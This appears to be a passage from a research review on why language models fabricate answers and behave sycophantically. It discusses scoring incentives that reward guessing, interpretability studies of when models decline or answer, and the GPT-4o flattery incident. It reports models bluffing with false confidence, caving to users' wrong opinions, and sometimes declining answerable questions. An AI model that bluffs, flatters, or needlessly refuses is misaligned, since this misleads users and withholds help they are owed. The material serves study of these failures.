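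| Chance of being right | Expected score, right-or-wrong grading | Expected score, 3 points off for an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Says "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives a little, but under its instructions an honest "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer that contains fabrications.

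A model's error rate can depend heavily on how it is told its answers will be scored. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly, got 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the rest. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly but got 76.8% wrong, nearly four times as many errors. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would count and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than o4-mini, 21.8% to 20.2%, but its errors rose to 76.7%. The two models could therefore answer about the same number of questions correctly, and GPT-5-mini's lower error rate in the first test came from declining more often. This is good evidence that much fabrication depends on a model's policy for when to answer, since an instruction alone more than tripled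 GPT-5-mini's errors.

Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that test makers write the penalty into the question, as many human exams do. They tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and with a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. On ordinary SimpleQA questions the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy. GPT-5 dropped from 49% to 42%, for example, so a developer who watched only accuracy would reject the safeguard. With the scoring rule in the question, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty. (When errors cost nothing, the model picked the better of its two answers and never declined.)

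The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but when it was 3 or 9 points per error, all four still scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had declined every question. Clear rules give a model a reason to act on its estimate of how likely it is to be right, but they don't make that estimate usable.

The experiment shows which safeguard looks better under each rule, but the researchers did not train a model under the new rules. *I-CALM* (2026) reviews training methods that reward a model for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues infer from the incentives that leaderboards are why fabrication persists. This is plausible, because developers choose data and methods partly by leaderboard scores, but the experiment does not test it.

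### Guesses, bluffs and lies

Scott Alexander's essay *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026) states this view most plainly. At school, Alexander guessed on multiple-choice questions but never wrote "John Smith" for a historical figure he couldn't name, although that would be right about once in 10,000 times. The tiny expected gain wasn't worth looking like an idiot. Language models have no shame, so they guess. Alexander thinks we need to explain why they sometimes don't hallucinate, and his answer is that companies partly train them out of it after pretraining.

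Alexander's claim that training rewards correct guesses and does not punish wrong ones is right about exam-style rewards but less exact about pretraining, where the loss does punish wrong guesses. For an unknown birthday, spreading the probability evenly over 365 dates gives an average loss of ln 365, or about 5.9. Putting 90% on one date and spreading the rest evenly gives about 8.2. Pretraining therefore teaches the model to spread probability over the possible answers when it doesn't know which is right. The false confidence appears when the model writes an answer, because it picks one date from that distribution, and "15 June" looks the same whether its probability was 90% or 1 in 365.

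Alexander also claims that when researchers observe a model hallucinating, features related to deception are active, so that it "fails an AI lie detector test." The essay cites no study for this, and the evidence from developers supports a weaker claim. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which its model Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was actually unsure of. That is consistent with bluffing, but a model can be unsure without deceiving anyone. Even if a deception feature were active during fabrication, it might be responding to invented content in general, such as fiction, and it need not be causing the answer. Some fabrications would also not be bluffs. In the misfire that Anthropic described in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a familiar name suppressed the tendency to decline, which could happen without the model registering that it was guessing.

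Alexander first called the essay "Lies, Not Hallucinations" and changed the title after friends objected. The new title is better because the model isn't withholding a truer answer.

### Whether fabrication is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models don't have to hallucinate. A program that looked up answers in a database, used a calculator for arithmetic and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never fabricate. Neither would a model that always said "I don't know". Several other researchers have claimed to prove that language models will always hallucinate, and people sometimes cite Kalai and colleagues' theorem for the same conclusion.

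The δ term in the bound allows for a model that always declines to answer. Suppose that when a birthday comes up, training texts give a date 90% of the time and say that it is unknown the other 10%. The model gives "I don't know" a probability of 1 when the texts give it 0.1, so δ is 0.9. It classifies only that reply as valid and so rejects all the true dates, which make up 90% of the true half of the quiz. This makes err_iiv 0.45. The bound comes to 0.9 − 2/364 − 0.9, which is slightly below zero, so a model that matches its training texts this poorly can avoid errors entirely.

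The theorem shows that a *calibrated* model must make errors on facts it could not learn. Calibrated here means calibrated to the training text, and post-training can remove this kind of calibration without harm. An assistant that declines whenever it is likely to be wrong is badly calibrated in this sense, but it could still be excellent at judging whether its own answers are correct.

The other proofs also depend on assumptions. Xu and colleagues (2024) used the theory of computation. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their proof, which defines hallucination as any disagreement between a computable model and a computable function that gives the true answers, and shows that no model avoids this on all inputs. This is easy to see for any single model, because one can take its answer to some question and define the truth as something else.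 By this definition, "I don't know" is also a hallucination unless the truth function returns those words. The proof rules out a model that can answer everything correctly, which few people expected to build, but it does not rule out a model that declines to answer when it should.

Kalai and colleagues describe results by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and by Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) as proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A model can avoid the invalid statements by producing less than the full range, which is usually enough for an assistant that answers questions.

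None of these theorems makes fabrication unavoidable in an assistant, but they do show that avoiding it means leaving some questions unanswered. Kalai and colleagues add that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no findable answer. Web search reduces the number of questions a model can't answer, but right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search fails.

In small tests, some assistants already fabricate little or nothing. Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own biography, and several, including the GPT-5 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5, invented nothing. But one person's biography is a narrow test, and harder tests give very different results.

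### Scoring rules in use and current rates

Since the 2025 paper, some testers and developers have adopted scoring that penalizes errors. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions scored at plus one for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for declining. The company later added it to its main index of model quality and dropped three accuracy tests, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Anthropic reports a net score of right minus wrong answers for its own models. A one-point penalty corresponds to t = 0.5, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever its answer is more than 50% likely to be right. These changes are still far from the general change that Kalai and colleagues asked for. Artificial Analysis continues to run GPQA Diamond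 and Humanity's Last Exam, and the *Nature* paper lists GPQA, the parent benchmark of GPQA Diamond, and Humanity's Last Exam among the tests that give no credit for uncertainty.

Scores on AA-Omniscience have risen fast since its launch, when the best models scored only slightly above zero. In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 33. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) shows Gemini 4 Carbon leading with 54 by autumn, even though the new version dropped the easiest questions and most models score lower on it. The timing fits the incentive argument, but the models' knowledge also improved, with the highest accuracy rising from 57% to 68% over the same months.

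The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct. It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't have the right answer, which is narrower than the name suggests. The spring rates below come from the website Live in the Future. The rate for Claude Fable 5.1 is calculated from its accuracy of 68% and its net score of 46, which imply that it got about 22% of all questions wrong.

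| Model | Season (2026) | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Spring | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring | 36% | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Autumn | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Autumn | 11% | 54 |

The lowest autumn rate was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. Rates among leading models from the same few months range from 4% to about 69%, and Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate of them, is near the top of that range. It should have one of the lowest rates if fabrication followed directly from gaps in knowledge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights, reports that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin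 of error.

A low fabrication rate doesn't prove that a model is good. Earlier in the autumn, the small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's list, at 1%. A model gets such a rate by declining almost every question it can't answer, no matter how many there are.

Rates also depend heavily on the test. OpenAI's own evaluation puts GPT-6 Astra at 4.2% and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.2%. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that the company changed these figures to 2% and 9.4% on launch day in September, then changed them back. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of questions in the test.

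## How a model decides whether to answer or decline

How often a model fabricates depends heavily on how readily it declines, and researchers have traced part of that decision inside several models.

### The "can't answer" response in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude's responses about Michael Batkin, the made-up person from Anthropic's steering experiment, show how a base model differs from an assistant. When the researchers gave Claude the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text, without conversation formatting, it behaved much like a base model and continued with "Pickleball" and a short description of the game. When they asked the same thing as a user's question, Claude apologized and said it could find no definitive record of him.

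To explain the apology, the researchers split Claude's activations into features, which are directions that each respond to something recognizable, such as a topic or a kind of request. They then traced which features raised or lowered others. A group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology. Features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and an assistant feed into this group, which explains the default that Anthropic reported. Features for unfamiliar names also promote the apology, and they too seem to be active for any name unless something suppresses them.

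The name Michael Jordan activates features specific to Jordan, which activate more general features for known people and known answers. These "known answer" features inhibit both the "unfamiliar name" and "can't answer" groups of features, and Claude answers "Basketball".

If this account is right, changing the "known answer" features should change Claude's decision in both cases. Boosting them had produced the chess answers about Batkin, and suppressing them for Jordan sometimes made Claude reply with a word like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the "unfamiliar name" features wasn't enough to make Claude decline the Jordan question. The interventions also had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity, and the researchers concluded they had found only part of the mechanism.

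The researchers had forced the Batkin fabrication, but they also studied one that Claude produced without their intervention. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, Claude said it could not confidently name one. The "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy and inactive for Batson. When the researchers suppressed these features in the Karpathy question, the "can't answer" features became stronger and Claude declined. When they activated the "known answer" features in the Batson question, Claude invented a paper.

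The Karpathy case is better evidence than the Batkin case because the researchers removed a fabrication that Claude had produced without their intervention. But it is only one prompt, and the same kind of suppression made Claude hesitate over Michael Jordan's sport, so using it as a general repair would probably prevent some correct answers. Claude's mistake was deciding to name a paper at all. The title it then chose was a sensible guess, since Karpathy is known for work on deep learning.

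### Known and unknown entities in open models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found a similar mechanism in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each dⱼ is a fixed direction, aⱼ is how active it is, and b is a constant. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty of λ times the number of nonzero aⱼ. The penalty keeps most directions inactive on any one input, which makes it easier to see what each one responds to.

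Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the rest. They scored each direction by taking the share of unknown entities that activated it and subtracting the share of known entities that did. A direction active for 90% of unknown entities and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. To find directions that separated unknown from known entities in all four types, they ranked each direction by its lowest score across the types.

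The best "unknown" direction responded to the invented player Wilson Brown, the invented film *20 Angry Men* and the misspelling "Michael Joordan", while the best "known" direction responded to LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*. As a further check, the researchers tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" directions were active more often, as expected.

They then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while asking it 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" direction made it decline almost every time, for all four types. Removing that direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream made it decline much less often. The "known" direction had a smaller effect, although in one example it made the model give Wilson Brown a birth date of August 1, 1994. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Meta's Llama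 3.1 8B.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not been taught to decline, yet the directions they found controlled whether the chat model declined. So the base model already distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones. In Gemma 2, the "unknown" direction also weakens the attention heads that fetch facts about an entity. Ferrando and colleagues infer that post-training reused this existing signal. If so, post-training only had to connect the signal to the words "I don't know".

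*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) found stronger effects in the newer Gemma-4-12B. It used a direction equal to the average activation for famous Polish athletes minus the average for obscure and invented ones. Pushing activations toward "unfamiliar" raised the share of famous athletes that the model declined to describe from 24% to 100%. Pushing them toward "familiar" lowered the share for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent, made-up biographies instead. Random directions of the same size only garbled its output. But Brzezinka tested the direction on the same athletes used to define it and applied it throughout the answer, so the result does not prove that the model's internal familiarity signal determines whether it answers.

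These experiments show that familiarity directions can cause or prevent fabrication. Steering with them doesn't fix fabrication selectively, because it made the models decline more often in general. The steering that stopped Gemma 2 from inventing facts about unknown people also made it decline to say where LeBron James was born.

### Models that recognize a name and answer anyway

A model can have the familiarity signal and still never decline to answer. Of the four model families that Brzezinka tested, only Gemma-4 declined any questions. The largest models from the other three, Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3, gave 1,600 answers each without declining once. Yet a probe could distinguish real entities from invented ones in all four families, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and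 1 is perfect.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compares four sizes of the Polish model Bielik. A probe separated famous from invented names almost perfectly even in the smallest, which has 1.5 billion weights. But that model described none of 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts, and the largest did so for 19. The grading was strict, and some answers failed because a length limit cut them off. Small models often identified the athlete correctly and then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The four models declined to answer in two of 2,520 responses.

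These models fabricate by default, since they have almost no working check that could misfire. Even Gemma-4's check does not test only knowledge. Gemma-4 declined to answer 52–64% of the time on real people, depending on their profession, and 3% of the time on cities. Brzezinka attributes this difference to a policy of caution about biographies.

The decision to decline can also fail when a model has a check and the relevant signal is present. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models on questions that have no definite answer or that come without the text needed to answer them. Just before the model's first word, they computed

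Δ = (score of the likeliest word that begins an answer) − (score of the likeliest word that begins an "I don't know").

The scores are logits, so a difference of Δ means that the first word is e^Δ times as likely as the second. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a Δ of 3.25, which made answering about 26 times as likely as declining by this measure. The sign of Δ matched whether the models then answered or declined 97.6% of the time. Δ was lower on average for unanswerable questions, so the models distinguished them from answerable ones to some extent, but Δ still favored answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

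Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that produce Δ, and found that a median of 5% of them mattered most. The parts that promote answering tend to act earlier than those that promote declining. On unanswerable questions, the push toward an answer built up through about 80% of the layers, even when the model eventually declined. The parts that promote declining acted late and were often too weak to reverse it.

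This seems to be the opposite of how Claude works, where declining is the default and knowledge turns it off. The models and methods differ, so both descriptions could be right, but it is safer to say that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default than to say that assistants in general do.

When Nguyen and colleagues amplified the parts that promote declining, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7%. The share of answerable questions that the models declined rose by almost as much, from 32.0% to 41.5%. Switching off the parts labeled as promoting answering mostly turned declined questions into answered ones, so the labels are too simple.

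Using a small classifier to read the same parts worked better than amplifying them. It raised the share of correct decisions from 69% to 81% and cut the share of answerable questions that were wrongly declined to 12.7%. If half the test questions were answerable, which fits the published figures, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell only from about 30% to 25%. Most of the gain came from answering questions that the models had needlessly declined.

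Nguyen and colleagues call fabrication a failure of control rather than of knowledge. That fits the questions they studied, but they did not examine wrong answers to answerable questions.

### Whether the internal signal tracks truth

A model may recognize a name, recall something about it and still be wrong. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is using a real association, because the two appear together in many texts. Cheang, Chan and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (October 2025) that the model's internal states look similar when it makes such an error and when it answers correctly.

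Researchers gave 12,293 factual prompts to each of two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. LLaMA completed 3,506 correctly. For each wrong answer, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's name to the place where the answer begins, and measured how much the probabilities of the next word changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, the model was relying heavily on what it had stored about the subject, and the researchers called the error *associated*. LLaMA made 1,406 associated errors. The other 7,381 errors were *unassociated*, such as a guess that Brenda Johnston, about whom the model had stored nothing, was born in Portland.

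Detectors were good at telling unassociated errors from correct answers and poor at telling associated ones. The AUROC figures were:

| What the detector reads | Unassociated, LLaMA | Associated, LLaMA | Unassociated, Mistral | Associated, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
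| Activations just before the answer | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

The method in the bottom row uses only the number of visits to the subject's Wikipedia page and no information from inside the model. It does nearly as well as the probes on LLaMA's unassociated errors. A probe that seems to detect falsehood may therefore mostly be detecting that the subject is obscure.

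Training the model to decline had similar limits. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors, LLaMA declined 82% of new prompts that led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the prompts it had previously answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new prompts that led to such errors.

Associated errors resemble correct answers partly by definition, because they are selected for depending on the subject as much as correct answers do. Cheang, Chan and colleagues checked this by disrupting other stages of the computation, and associated errors still resembled correct answers. But the results support a weaker claim than the paper's original title. An AUROC of 0.69 is too low to rely on but well above chance, so the activations contain some information that separates associated errors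 from correct answers. In the first version, the researchers denied that models encode truthfulness at all. In the revised paper, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), they say that internal states "mainly" reflect recall.

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* that a signal of correctness carries over between sets of questions. They added the word "True" or "False" after a model's own answer and trained a probe to tell whether the added word was right. Each word followed correct and wrong answers equally often, so the probe could not rely on the word alone or the answer's length alone. Probes trained on one set of trivia questions reached an AUROC of 0.68–0.74 on a second set and 0.57–0.68 on a third, which asks about obscure entities.

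This result is evidence against the claim that models encode nothing about correctness, though the signal is modest and the three models were small. It does not settle whether the signal reflects truth or recall, because recalled answers are right more often than guesses. A non-linear probe could therefore beat chance by combining the added word with a sign of recall. Bhandari and colleagues would need to test associated errors separately to rule this out.

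*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied how a wrong association can determine a model's answer even when the model also has the right fact. In one example, a model had to say which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. and had no connection with the All-Stars. The second clue rules out Clapton, but the model chose him, perhaps because its training text linked him more closely with the label.

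In a larger test, blanking out a single keyword shifted the model's preference about as much when its answer was right as when it was wrong, so the model also relies on strong associations when it answers correctly. Keywords pulled toward opposite answers in 19.3% of pairs when the model was wrong, compared with 13.7% when it was right. Tong and colleagues also trained three models further on facts about invented people. When they repeated one association more often, the models' later answers moved toward it.

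A detector built on this idea removes the most influential keyword from the question and runs the model again. The model often replaces a wrong answer with the right one, but tends to become uncertain if its first answer was right. On questions about scientists where the model had the necessary facts, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.91. So changing the question can reveal some errors that are hard to see in a single set of activations. However, the method compares two candidate answers, which an open question doesn't supply.

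### Errors a check could catch and errors it could not

A check based on familiarity should work best when the model has never encountered the name. If an assistant that normally declines such questions invents a sport for Michael Batkin, the check has failed to do what its developers added it to do. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) found that two recent models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, still claimed to recognize 14–20% of made-up names.

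The Karpathy error is harder to catch because the name is familiar. The "known answer" features responded to it somewhat as they respond to Michael Jordan, so in one sense they worked normally. But a model can recognize a person without knowing the particular fact it was asked for. Checking whether the model had recalled an answer, rather than whether it knew the name, might catch more of these errors. Among the most popular subjects in the study by Cheang and colleagues, 34% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors and 14% were associated ones, so about seven in ten errors on these subjects did not rest on a strong association. But the researchers did not report how well detectors work on popular subjects alone, where detectors can't use a subject's obscurity to identify errors.

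In both the Batkin and the Karpathy case, a check failed and the model guessed, as training rewards it for doing. The failed check fits the view that these errors are aberrations, while the guess fits the view that they are default behavior.

The aberration view helps much less with an error like Obama and Chicago. The model recognizes the name and recalls something about it, so a check on either would let the answer through. The same is true when the model learned a falsehood from its training text. Catching these errors requires something else, such as changing the question or consulting an outside source. Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's mistakes overall but 29% of its mistakes on the most popular subjects, which are probably the ones people ask about most.

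## Sycophancy and the path from a user's opinion to the answer

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI saw a problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces sycophancy in a GPT‑4o update to the reward signals in post-training. The model writes responses, several signals rate them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this change and several others, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".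 OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admitted that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

None of the tests OpenAI ran before launch tracked sycophancy. The standard evaluations generally looked good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, but the trial measured ratings, preferences and usage, which flattery is likely to improve. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it.

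The update therefore did well on the measures OpenAI was watching but fell short of the company's Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. This fits the default view, but OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with the same update trained without the new signal.

### What preference data reward

Researchers had already linked sycophancy to human ratings. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Even a hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer lowered accuracy, by up to 27% for Llama 2.

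To see what people's choices reward, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃),

where φᵢ is +1 if response A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. But no feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6%, and people also favored truthful responses.

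Developers usually train a preference model on such choices and use its scores as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested the Claude 2 preference model on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the correction usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time. The sycophantic responses were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each one as the best of 4,096 attempts.

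Some forms of sycophancy increased when Claude 2 was trained against this preference model with reinforcement learning. But in a separate test, using the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 responses reduced two forms of sycophancy. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human preferences can't be its only source.

A small bias in the reward can still have a large effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyzed training that maximizes reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. In the ideal case, it multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the reward and β is the strength of the training. In the simplest case, agreeing with a false claim always earns d more reward than correcting it. If the starting model agrees with probability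 p, the trained model agrees with probability p′, where

p′/(1 − p′) = e^(βd) · p/(1 − p).

A model that agreed 10% of the time before training would agree 23% of the time afterward with βd = 1, and 69% with βd = 3. A model that started at 1% would reach only 2.7% with βd = 1, so the bias does little harm on questions where the model is already confident. More generally, though, a few agreeable responses with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even if corrections earn more on average.

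Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta measured the bias again in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They scored how far each response leaned toward the user in three collections of human choices, including the one Sharma and colleagues had used (HH-RLHF).

| Preference data | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
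| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

Part of the gap comes from cases where the user was right. For false claims about morals or relationships, where agreement does the most harm, the gap was +23.4% in Chatbot Arena but −2.3% in Community Alignment. People's preference for agreement is evidently weak on average and depends on who is choosing and what they are asked to judge. *ELEPHANT* (2025) found a similarly uneven pattern in requests for personal advice, where preferred responses offered more emotional validation but treated the user's framing no differently. Neither study trained a model on these choices, so neither measured how much sycophancy that training would produce.

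Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained models on another source of reward, an AI judge that grades responses by a written rubric. They had Claude Opus write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." After 1,000 training steps, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the rubrics emphasized these values and 36.9% when they favored the opposite values. The researchers had selected these 20 values as likely to cause sycophancy, while 20 randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

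### How common sycophancy is now

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models, from GPT-4o Mini to Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages written to invite undeserved agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, depending on the model. This measure is broader than sycophantic agreement as defined here, because it includes moral claims and people's judgments of themselves. Still, the wide range shows that developers can avoid most of this behavior, at least on this test.

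When a one-paragraph profile of the user came directly before the message, the rate rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 points. It rose 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. OpenAI had suspected something similar in 2025, when it reported that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse.

### Where the opinion enters the model

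In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) followed a user's opinion through three open models. They wrote three prompts for each multiple-choice science question. In one example, the correct answer is (D), helium.

1. The plain prompt asks the question without an opinion, and the model answers (D).
2. The deceptive prompt adds that the user believes the answer is (B), hydrogen, and the model switches to (B).
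3. The label-swapped prompt contains no opinion but exchanges the two letters, so that (B) now stands for helium. The model again answers (B), this time correctly.

The third prompt is a control. The model's answer changes from (D) to (B) in the last two cases, but only the deceptive prompt contains an opinion. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly on its own and got wrong after the user stated an opinion.

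To find where the answer changes, they used patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. They saved the residual stream at the last token of the plain prompt, inserted it at the same layer while the model processed one of the other prompts, and checked whether the original answer came back. They measured this by

recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_target) / (Δ_plain − Δ_target),

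where Δ is the score for the original letter minus the score for the new one, and "target" means the deceptive or label-swapped run without patching. If Δ is 4 in the plain run, −2 in the deceptive run and 1 after patching, recovery is 3/6, or 0.5. If researchers patch a layer too early, recovery stays near zero, because later layers bring the opinion or the swapped label in again.

In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the label-swapped run had almost no effect before layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer, and a large effect from there on. In the deceptive run, recovery began to rise around layer 12. Some information about the user's opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

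Chen and colleagues then patched attention heads one at a time. Among the early heads, a head's effect in the deceptive run correlated only weakly with its effect in the label-swapped run (r = 0.26). Some of these heads, which the researchers named opinion heads, mattered only when there was an opinion. Among the later heads the correlation was 0.85, so mostly the same heads retrieve the answer whether the model is following an opinion or a changed label. These later heads seem to work normally during sycophantic agreement but receive input that points them to the wrong option.

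The opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's preferred option rather than the answer itself. When the researchers copied an opinion head's output from one question into an unrelated trivia question, it raised the probability of the first question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as an answer-retrieval head's output did. The pointer had little to refer to without the original prompt.

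Patching just four heads in Llama cut the rate of sycophantic answers from 100% (by construction) to 13.5%. Ablation is a cruder test, because it removes everything a head does. Even so, ablating a small set of heads removed most of the sycophancy and left accuracy on plain prompts nearly unchanged. The other two models spread the opinion over more heads, so ablating any single one helped less:

| Model | Sycophantic answers left after patching | Largest gain from ablating one head (deceptive prompts) | Largest loss from ablating one head (plain prompts) |
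|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral-7B | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.0% (10 heads) | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

The finding also holds for other wordings. Eight of Llama's top ten opinion heads were the same for open-ended trivia, for an opinion stated in a second turn, and for an opinion that described hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element without naming it. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", the overlap fell to four of ten and the correlation with the original effects fell to 0.27. Several of the heads specific to that question strongly encoded the model's first, correct answer, and the researchers think these heads suppress that answer. A repair aimed at the opinion heads could leave this kind of sycophancy in place. Gemma changed its answer after "Are you sure?" on only 0.8%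 of questions, too few to study.

This is one of the stronger results on the four failures, judged by the tests for a separable mechanism. The researchers showed that the heads cause the behavior in prompts where it occurs without intervention, and the same heads matter across several formats. However, the models are small, and the evidence for selectivity is less complete. Chen and colleagues measured the side effects of ablation on prompts that contain no opinion, where opinion heads should have little effect. They did not test any prompts in which the user's opinion was right.

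### Sycophantic and genuine agreement

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* that models handle sycophantic and genuine agreement separately, which would let developers suppress one without the other. They call agreement sycophantic if the user's claim is false and genuine if it is true, and they kept only questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally. For each behavior they computed a direction, the average activation with the behavior minus the average without it. They compared these directions by their cosine, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the cosine between the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement was about 0.99. It fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, and the directions partly realigned from layer 30 on. The pattern was similar in other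 models.

Vennemeyer and colleagues take this as evidence that sycophantic and genuine agreement are distinct behaviors in the model. But the two can look identical in the text, and by definition they differ in whether the claim is true. The model can answer these questions correctly, so the directions might separate because it represents whether the claim is true, even if a single mechanism produces both kinds of agreement.

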